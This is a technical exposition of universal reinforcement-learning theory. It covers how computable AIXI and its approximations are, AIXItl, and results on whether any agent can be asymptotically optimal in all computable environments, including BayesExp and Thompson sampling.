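Bounded rewards and summable discount weights guarantee that AIXI has an optimal policy, but no program can compute AIXI exactly. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) built on their 2015 paper to work out how far AIXI is from being computable. With a suitable definition of value, a program can approach a nearly optimal version of AIXI by successive approximation, although there is no way to tell how close it has come.

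### Degrees of computability

A number is *computable* if a program can calculate it to any desired precision, as with the geometric weight 0.95^k. It is *lower semicomputable* if a program can produce rising lower bounds that converge to it, though the program need not show how close each bound is. The universal discount weight 2^(−K(k)) is an example, because each shorter program found for k raises the bound.

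A number is *limit-computable* if a program can produce estimates that converge to it, even if they rise and fall on the way. Dividing the lower bounds on two lower semicomputable numbers gives such estimates of their quotient. The estimate rises when the bound on the numerator improves and falls when the bound on the denominator improves.

For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a policy takes a certain action after a certain history, the corresponding scale is the *arithmetical hierarchy*.

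| Class | What it takes to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ1 | a program that always halts with the right answer | Is n a prime number? |
| Σ1 | finding some k that proves a yes | Does program n ever halt? |
| Π1 | finding some k that proves a no | Does program n run forever? |
| Δ2 | a program whose answer changes finitely often and ends up right | Does program m halt while program n runs forever? |
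| Π2 | checking that for every i there is a suitable k | Does program n halt on every input? |
| Σ3 | finding a j such that for every i above j there is a suitable k | Does program n halt on all but finitely many inputs? |

The question "does program m halt while program n runs forever?" is in Δ2 because a program can start with the answer "no", change it to "yes" if m halts, and return to "no" if n halts too. Each class Δ(k+1) contains all of Σk and Πk. Beyond Δ2, even successive approximation fails unless the program can consult a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts. Leike and Hutter therefore require any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit-computable, which for policies means Δ2.

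### Upper and lower bounds

A policy is *ε-optimal* if its value after every history is less than ε below the best possible value. The table gives the classes that Leike and Hutter found in 2015 for optimal and ε-optimal policies. For example, "Π2-hard" means a program can translate every Π2 question into a question about what the policy does.

| Environment | Value | Horizon | Optimal | ε-optimal |
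|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, never breaks off | either | either | Δ2 | Δ1 |
| Known semimeasure | iterative | fixed lifetime | Δ3, Π2-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
| Known semimeasure | iterative | infinite, discounted | Δ4, Σ3-hard | Δ3, Π2-hard |
| Known semimeasure | recursive | either | Δ3, Π2-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
| Unknown (AIXI) | iterative | fixed lifetime | Δ3, Σ1-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
| Unknown (AIXI) | iterative | infinite, discounted | Δ4, Π2-hard | Δ3, Π2-hard |
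| Unknown (AIXI) | recursive | either | Δ3, Σ1-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |

The hardness results hold for specially constructed environments or, for AIXI, specially chosen universal computers. Whether they hold for every universal computer is unknown. Only the weaker result, that AIXI is not computable, is known to hold for all.

For any single lifetime, an optimal policy is trivially computable. With two actions and two percepts, for example, a policy for three steps is a table with 21 entries, and some program prints the best table. The difficulty is finding that program, so Leike and Hutter treat the lifetime m as an input and ask for one method that works for every m.

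### Cutting off the plan

In a known environment that never ends, a program can find an ε-optimal policy because it needs to plan only to a finite depth. With γ = 0.95, just under 5% of the discount weight remains after 59 steps. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything later adds less than 0.05 to the value of any policy. A plan that is best over 59 steps is therefore within 0.05 of the best plan of any length, which is close enough for ε = 0.1. An agent that replans 59 steps ahead at every step also loses less than 0.05, because rewards are never negative and so each new plan is worth at least as much as what remains of the old one.

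Other discounts require deeper planning. To leave the same 5% of the remaining discount weight beyond its plan, an agent at step 100 has to plan 1,900 steps ahead under the quadratic discount and about 10^40 steps ahead under the near-harmonic one. Each depth is finite, so the class is Δ1 in every case, but the computation needed for exhaustive search grows exponentially with depth. With two actions and two percepts, there are already about 3 × 10^35 possible action-percept sequences over 59 steps.

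An exactly optimal policy is harder to find because two actions may have the same value. A sufficiently precise calculation will show that two values differ, but no finite precision can confirm that they are equal. A program can choose one action provisionally and switch if the other turns out to be better. Its choice is eventually right, which puts the policy in Δ2, but the program can't detect when its choice is final.

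### Missing probability

If the environment is a probability measure, lower bounds on the probabilities also give upper bounds. Suppose there are two possible percepts, and a program has computed lower bounds of 0.29 and 0.70 on their probabilities. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the first lies between 0.29 and 0.30.

AIXI's universal mixture is only a semimeasure, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can sum to less than 1. Lower bounds on these probabilities therefore don't provide upper bounds that are sure to converge to the true values. To predict the next percept, AIXI divides the probability of the longer history by that of the history so far. Both are lower semicomputable, so the quotient is limit-computable. Under the recursive definition, the value is also limit-computable, which puts ε-optimal AIXI in Δ2. Exact AIXI must also resolve possible ties between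 actions, which raises the bound to Δ3.

Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that AIXI is not computable. If it were, some program could describe an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and reward 1 at every step after the first deviation. This environment would have some positive weight w in the mixture. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, so its expected value in this environment would fall towards 0 and eventually below w. But deviating would have a value of at least w, because the environment's weight would never fall below w. AIXI would therefore deviate from its own policy, which is impossible.

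Leike and Hutter's proof that ε-optimal AIXI is limit-computable needs a small repair. The policy in the proof estimates the value of each action to within ε/2 and takes the action with the highest estimate. Each choice loses less than ε of value, but the losses can accumulate. Suppose γ = 0.95 and the agent can start an endless stream of rewards of 1 at any time. Starting now has value 1, and starting one step later has value 0.95. With ε = 0.1, the estimates at every step might be 0.96 for starting and 0.97 for waiting, so the agent would never start. A tolerance that shrinks with time, such as ε · 2^(−k) at step k, keeps the total loss below ε. Leike and Hutter allow ε to shrink at any computable rate, so the repaired policy is still limit-computable.

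### How much do ties matter?

The proof that exactly optimal policies are Π2-hard uses an environment that first shows the agent a randomly chosen number n. The agent then chooses between a safe action, which gives reward 1 at every later step, and a risky action, which makes the environment run program n on a hidden, randomly chosen input. If the program halts, the agent receives reward 1 at every later step; otherwise, it receives no further percepts. The program's running time does not reduce the agent's discounted reward, because rewards are discounted by the number of percepts, not by computing time.

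The risky action is as good as the safe one only if program n halts on every input. If the agent always takes the risky action in a tie, its choice reveals whether program n halts on every input, which is a Π2 question. But always taking the safe action is also optimal here, and it is trivial to compute. The theorem therefore shows that following a fixed tie-breaking rule is hard, not that every optimal policy in this environment is hard to find.

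The lower bound for ε-optimal AIXI does not depend on ties. In its construction, one action gives a reward of 1/2 forever, and the other gives a reward of 1 forever if program n halts and 0 otherwise. The universal computer gives this environment so much weight that the wrong choice always lowers the value by at least 1/8. Any policy within 1/9 of the optimum therefore solves the halting problem.

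Hutter wrote in 2003 that an algorithm exists whose outputs converge to AIXI's exact action. This is true whenever one action is strictly best. If two actions tie, the estimates of their values converge to the same number, but which estimate is higher can keep changing forever, so the output may never settle on one action.

The theorems in the 2017 paper prove that AIXI is not limit-computable only in the case of the iterative value with an infinite horizon, and only for some universal computers, though the abstract states the result without these restrictions. With the recursive value, exact AIXI is in Δ3 and can be Σ1-hard, but it remains open whether it is also in Δ2, meaning limit-computable.

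Another way to deal with ties is to allow random answers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses *reflective oracles*, which answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. The oracle answers at random where a definite answer would contradict itself. The paper extends the known limit-computable reflective oracles from two-symbol alphabets to larger ones. It studies agents in games with other agents, so it does not tighten the bounds for AIXI.

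### Iterative and recursive value

The infinite horizon makes AIXI harder to compute only under the iterative definition, which was originally used for AIXI with discounting. The iterative definition counts a reward only if the interaction continues forever afterwards, while the recursive definition counts every reward.

Leike and Hutter show with an example that the iterative definition can fail to maximise expected reward. One action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a small reward, say 0.01, and the environment continues forever without further reward. The iterative value of the first action is 0, because every history that begins with it ends. An agent using this definition therefore chooses the second action.

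Under the iterative definition, an agent can't plan only up to a distant cutoff. Discounting makes the rewards after the cutoff negligible, but if the environment ends there, all the early rewards are cancelled too. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1/2 forever, and the other gives 1 at each step for as long as program n halts on the next input in a list. If the program first fails to halt on input 101, the agent collects 100 rewards. With γ = 0.95, the recursive value of this action is about 0.994, but its iterative value is 0. An agent using the iterative definition therefore has to know whether the program halts on every input, and on a suitable universal computer this makes even ε-optimal AIXI Π2-hard.

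With a fixed lifetime m, only the first m steps need checking, and the iterative definition of value is no harder to compute than the recursive one. The journal version uses the recursive value in all its main results, which removes the difference between finite and infinite horizons.

### What the results assume about rewards and discounts

All the bounds assume finitely many actions and percepts, rewards between 0 and 1, and a lower semicomputable discount sequence with a finite sum. For known environments that never stop producing percepts, Leike and Hutter also assume a computable discount. Strictly speaking, their proof needs computable tail weights as well, because a program has to find where to cut off the plan. Computable weights do not guarantee computable tail weights. For example, suppose the weight of step k is the sum of 2^(−p) over all p such that program number p halts after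 exactly k steps. A program can calculate each weight, but calculating the tail weights would solve the halting problem.

The universal discount 2^(−K(k)) is lower semicomputable, so the upper bounds for AIXI still apply. With the recursive value, ε-optimal AIXI remains limit-computable and exact AIXI remains in Δ3, even though the agent's horizon grows faster than any computable function.

In a known environment, however, the truncation proof fails. Suppose a program could find, for every step, a later step with at most 5% of the remaining weight at or after it. Applying the program j times, starting from step 1, would give a step t_j with at most 0.05^j of the total weight at or after it. But a fixed-length program could compute t_j from j, so t_j would have a short description and its own weight would be at least a constant divided by j². For large j, this weight would exceed 0.05^j, which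 is a contradiction. So no program can find these cut-off points, and the proof does not show that ε-optimal policies are computable. They are still limit-computable by the general bound.

Non-negative rewards simplify the calculation because each further step, and each further program that produces output, cannot lower the expected total. Wyeth and Hutter proved in 2025 that the recursive value at the start is lower semicomputable if all rewards are non-negative and 0 is among them. This generally fails with negative rewards, because a program that has not yet produced its output may still add a negative reward. If all rewards are zero or negative, the value can be approximated from above instead.

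Wyeth and Hutter note that their result does not directly improve the bound for ε-optimal AIXI, which needs only a limit-computable value. Negative rewards do not worsen that bound either. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, cutting off the recursive value at a depth where little weight remains leaves a finite sum of limit-computable terms, so ε-optimal AIXI is still in Δ2.

### AIXItl

A limit-computable policy may take arbitrarily long to settle on an action. Hutter also defined *AIXItl*, an agent that always chooses an action in bounded time. It considers only programs that are at most l bits long and run for at most t computing steps per interaction. Each program has to output an action and an estimate of its own future reward.

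A program could get its action chosen by overestimating its expected reward, so AIXItl uses only programs with a proof that their estimate never exceeds their true expected reward in the universal mixture. Before the interaction starts, AIXItl searches all strings up to a chosen length l_P for valid proofs and keeps the programs they cover. At each step, it runs these programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

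There are about 2^l candidates, so each step takes on the order of t · 2^l operations. With l = 100 and t = 1,000,000, this is about 10^36 operations, or about 40 billion years on a computer that performs 10^18 operations per second. The search for proofs takes even longer, on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P), because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

AIXItl's computation time per step does not depend on the horizon. Hutter also considered a more direct method, which averages over all environments within the same limits and searches every possible sequence of actions and percepts h steps ahead. Its computation time per step is t · 2^l multiplied by (number of actions × number of percepts)^h. With two actions, two percepts and the 59-step plan, the extra factor is about 3 × 10^35. AIXItl avoids this factor by leaving the planning to the candidate programs, which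 may use any shortcut that can be justified.

AIXItl's value estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof that it never overestimates its own value. AIXItl can still miss a program that acts well but does not output a value estimate that justifies its actions, or one that never overestimates its value but has no proof of this within l_P bits. The time limit also matters. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that some tasks have a computable optimal policy, yet every policy with substantially less computing time does arbitrarily worse. This requires arbitrarily large penalties, since the loss in value can never exceed 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

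Hutter expected AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as the limits grow. His argument requires the best value to be lower semicomputable, meaning that it can be approximated from below, because only then can programs prove estimates that come ever closer to it. Wyeth and Hutter showed that this holds for non-negative rewards that include 0, though whether AIXItl converges also depends on the strength of the proof system. If rewards can be negative, the value is generally not lower semicomputable, so Hutter's argument does not apply.

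## Can any agent become optimal in every computable environment?

AIXI earns the highest expected reward in the universal mixture, but it is not guaranteed to eventually do as well in its real environment as an agent that knew that environment from the start. Under some discount sequences, no deterministic policy has this guarantee in every computable environment. Hutter had expected AIXI to have something like this guarantee, since it never rules out the real environment and never stops updating its weights.

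### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

No agent can match an informed agent from the first step in every computable environment. In an example by Hutter, the agent first chooses between two actions. One leads to "heaven", with reward 1 forever, and the other to "hell", with reward 0 forever. A second environment swaps the effects of the two actions. Whatever a policy does first, it goes to hell in one of the two environments, where an informed agent would earn reward 1 at every step.

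Lattimore and Hutter therefore compare the agent only with what is still achievable from its current position. Let h_t be the history before step t when policy π acts in environment μ, and let V*(μ, h_t) be the highest value that any policy can attain from there. The gap at step t is

gap_t = V*(μ, h_t) − V(π, μ, h_t)

A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* in a class of environments if, for every μ in the class,

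lim_{t→∞} gap_t = 0

It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if, for every μ in the class,

lim_{n→∞} (gap_1 + gap_2 + … + gap_n)/n = 0

If the environment or the policy is random, the limit must hold with probability 1. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out that both limits would be trivial if value were not divided by the tail weight.

An example from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows how the two definitions differ. One action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the agent takes the second action at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. With γ = 0.95, the gap at each of these steps is at least 0.05, so the gap does not converge to zero. But each missed reward adds at most 1 to the sum of all gaps, so the 20 mistakes in the first million steps produce an average gap of about 0.00002, and the average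 goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent can therefore make infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the fraction of steps with mistakes goes to zero.

Both definitions compare values along the history that the agent produces, including its early mistakes. In the heaven-and-hell example, an agent in hell has a value of 0 from step 2 onwards, as would any other agent in its place, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as strongly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and consider it an unavoidable consequence of learning in environments where some mistakes are permanent. An agent can therefore meet either definition without any caution. This makes the negative results below more striking, because they do not depend on traps.

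### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter made "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal" the main claim of his 2003 introduction. His chief evidence was that the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the agent's actual history. He added that this alone does not make the agent's behaviour converge to that of an informed agent. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) he still found it plausible that AIXI was the optimal general learner, but conceded that "victory cannot be claimed yet". Lattimore and Hutter describe the specific conjecture as weak asymptotic optimality in all computable stochastic environments. (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives it in the strong form.)

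An agent can fail to become optimal because its history contains no evidence about actions it does not take. Suppose there are two candidate environments and γ = 0.95. In both, action A always gives reward 1/2. Action B always gives 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second. Trying B once lowers value by 0.025 in the first environment and raises it by 0.5 in the second, where the agent then keeps taking B. A Bayesian agent therefore tries B only if the second environment has a weight above 1/21. If the weight is 1/100, the agent takes A at every step, and its weights never change because A gives the same reward in both environments. If the second environment is the real one, the agent's value stays 0.5 below the optimum forever.

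A designer could fix this case by giving the second environment more weight. But in 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that no choice of weights works once the mixture contains all computable deterministic environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the following version of the proof.

In an environment μ, the agent starts at home, where it receives a reward of 1/2 for each step it stays. It can also take a trip, which gives no reward and then returns it home. A trip that starts at step t lasts until the remaining discount weight is at most 1/t of what it was at step t. With γ = 0.95, a trip lasts 135 steps if it starts at step 1,000 and 270 steps if it starts at step 1,000,000.

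Suppose AIXI goes on infinitely many trips in μ. At the start of a trip at step t, its true value is at most 1/t. Since AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, the value it expects in the mixture must also fall towards 0 at the starts of these trips. But μ always keeps at least its initial weight w, because it is deterministic and consistent with every observation so far. Staying at home is worth 1/2 in μ, and so at least w/2 in the mixture. AIXI chooses the policy with the highest value in the mixture, so the value it expects can never fall below w/2. This contradicts the fall towards 0, so AIXI must stop travelling after some step t₀.

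Now let ν be an environment identical to μ up to t₀, after which the action that starts a trip in μ gives reward 1 every time the agent takes it. This environment is computable, since specifying it takes only μ and the number t₀. AIXI has the same experiences in ν as in μ, so it stays at home and receives 1/2 per step when it could receive 1. The gap is 1/2 at every later step, so AIXI is not even weakly optimal.

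Orseau called this the "good enough effect". By its own weights, AIXI is right to stay at home, since the expected gain from another trip is smaller than the expected loss. Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, because people usually assume that Bayesian agents strike the right balance between *exploration* (trying actions to learn about them) and *exploitation* (using what they already know).

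AIXI's counterpart does better in narrower classes of environments. Hutter showed that if any policy is *self-optimising* in a class, then so is the policy that is optimal for a mixture over that class. In Lattimore and Hutter's form, the property requires the gap between the policy's value and the optimal value to vanish along every infinite history, including histories the policy would never produce. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, one class with a self-optimising policy consists of finite-state environments in which the agent can always get back to every state, provided its horizon grows without limit. Exploring such an environment from scratch takes a fixed number of steps, which becomes a negligible part of a growing horizon.

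Hutter also argued that nobody can blame AIXI for failing at a task that no policy can solve. This defence fails for weak optimality under geometric discounting, because Lattimore and Hutter constructed a policy other than AIXI that is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. Their impossibility theorems support the defence for other discounts and for the strong definition of optimality.

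### No strongly optimal policy

Lattimore and Hutter prove three negative results for the class of all deterministic computable environments. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the discount weights have a finite sum, and that the sum of the remaining weights is positive at every step. The last condition excludes a fixed lifetime, since an agent would have nothing to optimise after its final step. Every environment in the proofs has two actions, "up" and "down", and no observations apart from the reward.

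The first result is that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the discount sequence is computable. The proof begins with an environment μ in which the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, so the optimal value is always 1/2.

Let H_t(1/4) be, as before, the smallest h for which the steps from t to t + h hold more than a quarter of the remaining weight. A long run starts at t if the agent goes down at all of these steps. At the start of a long run, the agent's value is at most 3/4 · 1/2 = 3/8, which is 1/8 below the optimum. A strongly optimal policy π can therefore make only finitely many long runs in μ, so there is a time T such that no long run starts at T or later.

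The second environment, ν, is identical to μ before step T. From then on, up still gives a reward of 1/2 and down still gives 0, until the agent completes a long run that started at T or later. The final step of that run earns 1, and so does every later down. Since π never completes such a run, it has the same history in ν as in μ, and its value is at most 1/2. An agent that always goes down receives no reward for at most a quarter of the remaining weight and then receives 1 per step, so its value is at least 3/4. The value of π is therefore at least 1/4 lower than this agent's at every step from T onwards.

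With γ = 0.95, a long run takes six steps. In ν, the first five give no reward and the sixth already gives 1, so going down is worth 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. An agent that no longer tries going down six times in a row will never discover this reward.

Under geometric discounting, a simpler argument would work for μ. Even a single down action lowers value by 0.025, so a strongly optimal policy has to give up the action entirely. If the horizon grows, this loss shrinks over time, and the agent could keep trying the action. The proof uses long runs so that it also covers these discounts.

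The environment ν has to detect a long run, so H_t(1/4) must be computable. This requires computable tail weights as well as computable weights, and all the usual discounts have both. Lattimore and Hutter think strongly optimal policies probably exist for some incomputable discount sequences, but they expect such sequences to be pathological.

### No computable weakly optimal policy

The second result has the shortest proof. Given a computable policy π, let the environment give a reward of 0 if the agent does what π would do after the same history, and 1 if it does anything else. The environment is computable because π is. An agent that follows π receives 0 forever, while one that always deviates from π receives 1 forever. The gap is 1 at every step under any discount, so π is not weakly optimal.

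Lattimore and Hutter do not claim novelty here and cite an earlier use of the method by Legg. The result applies to AIXItl, the version of AIXI with limits on program length and computing time, but not to AIXI itself, which is not computable. There is a computable environment in which AIXItl never receives any reward, although an agent that always did the opposite of AIXItl would receive the maximum. However, running that environment requires running a copy of AIXItl at every step.

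### No weakly optimal policy under the quadratic discount

Lattimore and Hutter's third result is that no policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal under the discount γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)), whose tail weight is Γ_t = 1/t.

In the first environment, μ, going up gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives 1/2 − ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1/2. Trying down is now only slightly worse than exploiting. In a full run at step t, the agent goes down at every step from t to 2t − 1. A full run at step 1,000 lasts 1,000 steps, about as long as the agent has already been acting.

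To see what a full run costs, consider a single down at step k. It lowers the value at each step s up to k by ε · γ_k/Γ_s, which is ε · s/(k(k+1)). Adding this up over all s from 1 to k gives exactly ε/2. The t downs in a full run therefore add εt/2 to the sum of the gaps over the first 2t − 1 steps, and the average gap at the end of the run is more than ε/4. (Lattimore and Hutter use a rougher estimate and obtain ε/16, which is enough for the proof.)

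The average gap is above ε/4 by the end of each full run, however far apart the runs are. Suppose the agent makes one full run at step 1,000 and the next at step 1,000,000. The average gap falls to about 0.02ε between them, but it is above ε/4 again by the end of the second run. If full runs occur infinitely often, the average therefore cannot converge to zero. So for any weakly optimal policy π, there is a step T after which no full run begins.

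The second environment, ν, again agrees with μ before T. From then on, up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 1/2 − ε until the agent completes a full run that began at T or later. After that, down gives 1. One list of cases in the paper assigns the 1/2 to down instead of up, which does not fit the calculation that follows. The policy π never completes a full run, so it never encounters a difference between ν and μ, and its value stays at or below 1/2.

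An agent that goes down at every step from t onwards, with t at least T, receives 1/2 − ε for t steps and then 1 forever. Its value is at least

t · [(1/2 − ε) · (1/t − 1/(2t)) + 1/(2t)] = 3/4 − ε/2

For ε = 1/4 this is 5/8, which exceeds 1/2 by 1/8. The gap is at least 1/8 at every step from T onwards, so the average gap cannot converge to zero either. A smaller ε reduces the reward lost to exploration and widens the gap, up to almost 1/4. The proof still works because weak optimality in μ rules out even a small average loss that keeps recurring.

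The quadratic agent has to explore for this long because, at step t, half of its remaining weight lies at step 2t or later. A reward that becomes available only after t steps of searching is therefore still worth having, and a shorter search would not reveal it. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.95, by contrast, half of the weight lies within the next 14 steps. A 14-step run of downs adds at most 14ε to the sum of the gaps, or 0.000014ε to their average at step 1,000,000. A geometric agent can repeat such runs forever if it makes them rare enough.

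The third theorem shows a drawback of the quadratic discount's main advantage, its freedom from a preset time scale. Lattimore and Hutter expected the result to extend to other computable discounts under which the horizon keeps pace with the agent's age. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports that Lattimore proved in 2013 that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal unless the horizon shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the agent's age. Therefore, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal under any power discount or the near-harmonic discount.

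### Which assumptions carry the proofs?

Lattimore and Hutter define a policy as a function from histories to actions, so their theorems cover only deterministic policies. The first and third proofs can choose T because a deterministic policy has exactly one history in μ, and that history contains a last long run or a last full run. A policy that explores at random may have no such last run.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t. The probability goes to zero, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the agent keeps exploring forever. It explores about 14 times in the first million steps. Its value at any moment is an average over what it may do next, and a small chance of exploring lowers that average only slightly. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal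 in General Environments* (2016) left open whether a random policy could be strongly optimal, and the 2019 paper answered the question with an agent that succeeds if its horizon is bounded.

The size of the class matters as much. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) considers a finite list of deterministic environments and geometric discounting. The agent picks the environment where the best policy would earn the most reward, follows that policy, and removes the environment from the list if a prediction fails. Since the list is finite, the agent eventually picks an environment that it never has to remove. The reward predicted there is at least as high as the most the agent could earn in the real environment, and the agent does receive it, so the agent is optimal from then on even if it has picked the wrong environment.

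This agent is deterministic and strongly optimal on every finite list. With 100 environments and γ = 0.95, its value is more than 0.1 below the optimum on at most about 4,600 steps. In the two-environment example above, it would try action B immediately. The argument fails for the class of all computable environments because that class contains a version of ν for every T. However long the agent has searched without finding the reward, in some remaining environments the reward becomes available later.

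The negative results depend less on the other assumptions. They still hold with infinitely many actions and observations, as long as one can list them. Restricting the class to deterministic environments makes the theorems stronger, because a policy that fails in that class also fails in any class that contains it.

### What the results mean for building general agents

The second theorem seems discouraging for anyone who wants to build a general agent, because any agent they build will be computable. Lattimore and Hutter offer four replies.

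They suggest that a program with access to true random numbers might be weakly optimal, though elsewhere in the paper they call this unlikely and leave the question open. A small change to their proof shows that randomness is not enough. Suppose a program calculates a probability for each of two actions and then draws one at random. An environment can calculate the same probabilities and give a reward of 1 for only one of the actions, chosen so that its probability is at most 0.6. Such an action always exists, and an approximate calculation is enough to find it. The agent's expected reward is then at most 0.6 at every step, while an agent that knows the environment receives 1. Randomness helps against the first and third theorems, but it does not help a computable agent against the second.

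Lattimore and Hutter also reply that the environment in the second proof is about as complex as the policy that fails in it. Only an adversary would build such an environment, and the world does not generally seem adversarial. An exception is an environment that contains another learning agent, where each agent might have to become ever more complex to outdo the other. They also think that a computable policy could be weakly optimal in some extremely large class that excludes such adversaries. Given a source of random numbers, their own weakly optimal policy is computable for finite-state environments with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

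This is a good answer to the second theorem but not to the other two, whose proofs use environments that need no copy of the agent. Those environments consist of a simple rule about long runs and the number T. A T of around one million takes only about 20 bits to write down, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. The rule doesn't require an adversary either. Anything that yields a reward only after a long, unrewarding effort, and has not yielded one before, works in much the same way.

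Lattimore and Hutter also point out that people usually care about how an agent behaves soon, not in the limit. An agent could do well or badly for its first billion steps whether or not it passes any asymptotic test. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that the guarantees on learning speed that are standard for simpler problems are impossible in general environments.

The remaining option is to accept that weak asymptotic optimality is too strong a requirement and look for a weaker one that is still useful. Allowing more mistakes is not a promising way to find one. Lattimore and Hutter already chose the most lenient limit on the number of serious errors that they thought made sense, and no deterministic agent can meet even that limit under the quadratic discount.

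## Which horizons let an exploring agent become optimal in the limit?

With geometric discounting, some agents are weakly optimal in every deterministic computable environment. Alongside their impossibility theorems, Lattimore and Hutter proved this by constructing a policy that never stops exploring. Later work extended the result to random environments and longer horizons, and one later agent achieves strong optimality. The guarantee an agent can have depends largely on how fast its horizon grows.

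### Exploring in bursts

Lattimore and Hutter's policy uses a fixed list of all deterministic computable environments. It normally takes the best action for the first environment on the list that is consistent with everything observed so far. At each step n, it also has a 1/n chance of starting a burst of about log n random actions. With natural logarithms, this comes to about 100 exploratory steps in the first million.

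The proof first shows that the agent eventually settles on one environment ν. The agent moves down the list only when an observation contradicts its current environment, and it never moves past the real environment μ, because no observation contradicts μ. However, ν may still be wrong about the results of actions that the agent does not normally take.

Suppose the best policy for ν is not weakly optimal in μ. Then its gap exceeds some fixed size, say 0.1, so often that infinitely many bursts start at steps with such a gap. With γ = 0.95, the first 45 steps hold just over 90% of the discount weight, so the gap would be below 0.1 if ν correctly predicted the result of following μ's best policy for 45 steps. Following that policy for 45 steps must therefore produce an observation that contradicts ν. With two possible actions, a random burst of at least 45 steps matches the policy's first 45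 actions with probability 2^(−45). This probability is the same for every such burst, and there are infinitely many, so one is certain to match eventually. The agent would then drop ν, contradicting the assumption that it keeps ν forever. The best policy for ν is therefore weakly optimal in μ, and the bursts are too rare to affect the long-run average.

The guarantee gives no useful limit on how long the agent takes to become optimal. If only one sequence of 45 actions reveals the error, the agent needs about 35 trillion bursts on average. The number of bursts grows only as the logarithm of time, so this would take about e^(35 trillion) steps.

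A constant horizon matters because it keeps the required sequence at a fixed length. If the agent instead had to match c · ln n steps at age n, its chance of a match would be about n^(−0.69c). For c above 1.45, these chances have a finite sum, so even an agent that started a burst at every step might never find the right sequence. Lattimore and Hutter expected their theorem to extend easily to logarithmic horizons if they adjusted the length and frequency of the bursts. For large c, the agent would also need a better way to choose its exploratory actions.

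The policy does not contradict any of the three impossibility theorems, because it is only weakly optimal, its horizon is constant, and no program can compute it. Computing it would require finding the first consistent environment on the list, which no program can do. Lattimore and Hutter note that fixing suitable random sequences in advance gives a deterministic policy with the same guarantee.

### BayesExp and horizons that grow slowly

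BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter presented in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (2014), explores by following the most informative plan. It measures information by the expected reduction in the entropy, or uncertainty, of its beliefs about the environment. If the plan's expected information gain exceeds a threshold ε_t, the agent follows the plan for H steps. Those steps carry all but a fraction ε_t of the remaining discount weight. Otherwise, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward, as AIXI would. The threshold falls to zero over time.

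According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, BayesExp is weakly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if its horizon H never shrinks and H/ε_t becomes negligible compared with the agent's age t. The second condition comes from a limit on the total time spent exploring. If the initial beliefs have a finite entropy of E bits, the agent can expect to gain at most E bits of information over its lifetime. Every exploration phase up to step t is expected to yield more than ε_t bits, so the expected number of phases is at most E/ε_t. Each phase lasts at most H steps, so the expected exploration time is at most E · H/ε_t steps.

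With γ = 0.95, E = 10 and ε_t = 1/ln t, this limit is about 7,200 steps in the first million, or 0.7%. In the first billion steps it is about 12,400, or 0.001%. (These are averages under the agent's initial beliefs. In the real environment the limit can be larger by a constant factor, which is 1 divided by that environment's initial weight.)

A suitable threshold exists whenever the horizon, as a fraction of the agent's age, shrinks toward zero. The weights e^(−√k)/√k, for example, meet this condition even though their horizon grows without limit. The quadratic discount fails it because, at age t, covering 90% of the remaining weight takes 9t steps, so a single exploration phase would last nine times as long as the agent's past.

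BayesExp makes no random choices, so it is consistent with the impossibility theorems only because of its horizon and because it isn't computable. Together, BayesExp and Lattimore's 2013 theorem answer a question that Lattimore and Hutter left open in 2011. They show that, for discounts whose horizon never shrinks, a weakly optimal deterministic policy exists exactly when the horizon divided by the agent's age tends to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also gives a limit-computable version of BayesExp, which is as close to computable as a weakly optimal agent can reasonably be.

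### Thompson sampling and optimality in mean

Thompson sampling needs no condition on the horizon. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for H steps, and draws again. Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that the expected gap tends to zero in every computable environment, a property they call *asymptotic optimality in mean*.

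The idea is easiest to see with deterministic environments. If the agent draws an environment with higher predicted reward than the real one can provide, following the plan for that environment earns less than expected, and the agent rules the environment out. If the predicted reward is too low, the results of following the plan may still match the prediction, so the agent may not rule the environment out this way. But the agent also keeps drawing environments whose plans work well in reality, since the real environment always retains some weight. Those plans earn more than is possible in the pessimistic environment, so the agent rules it out too.

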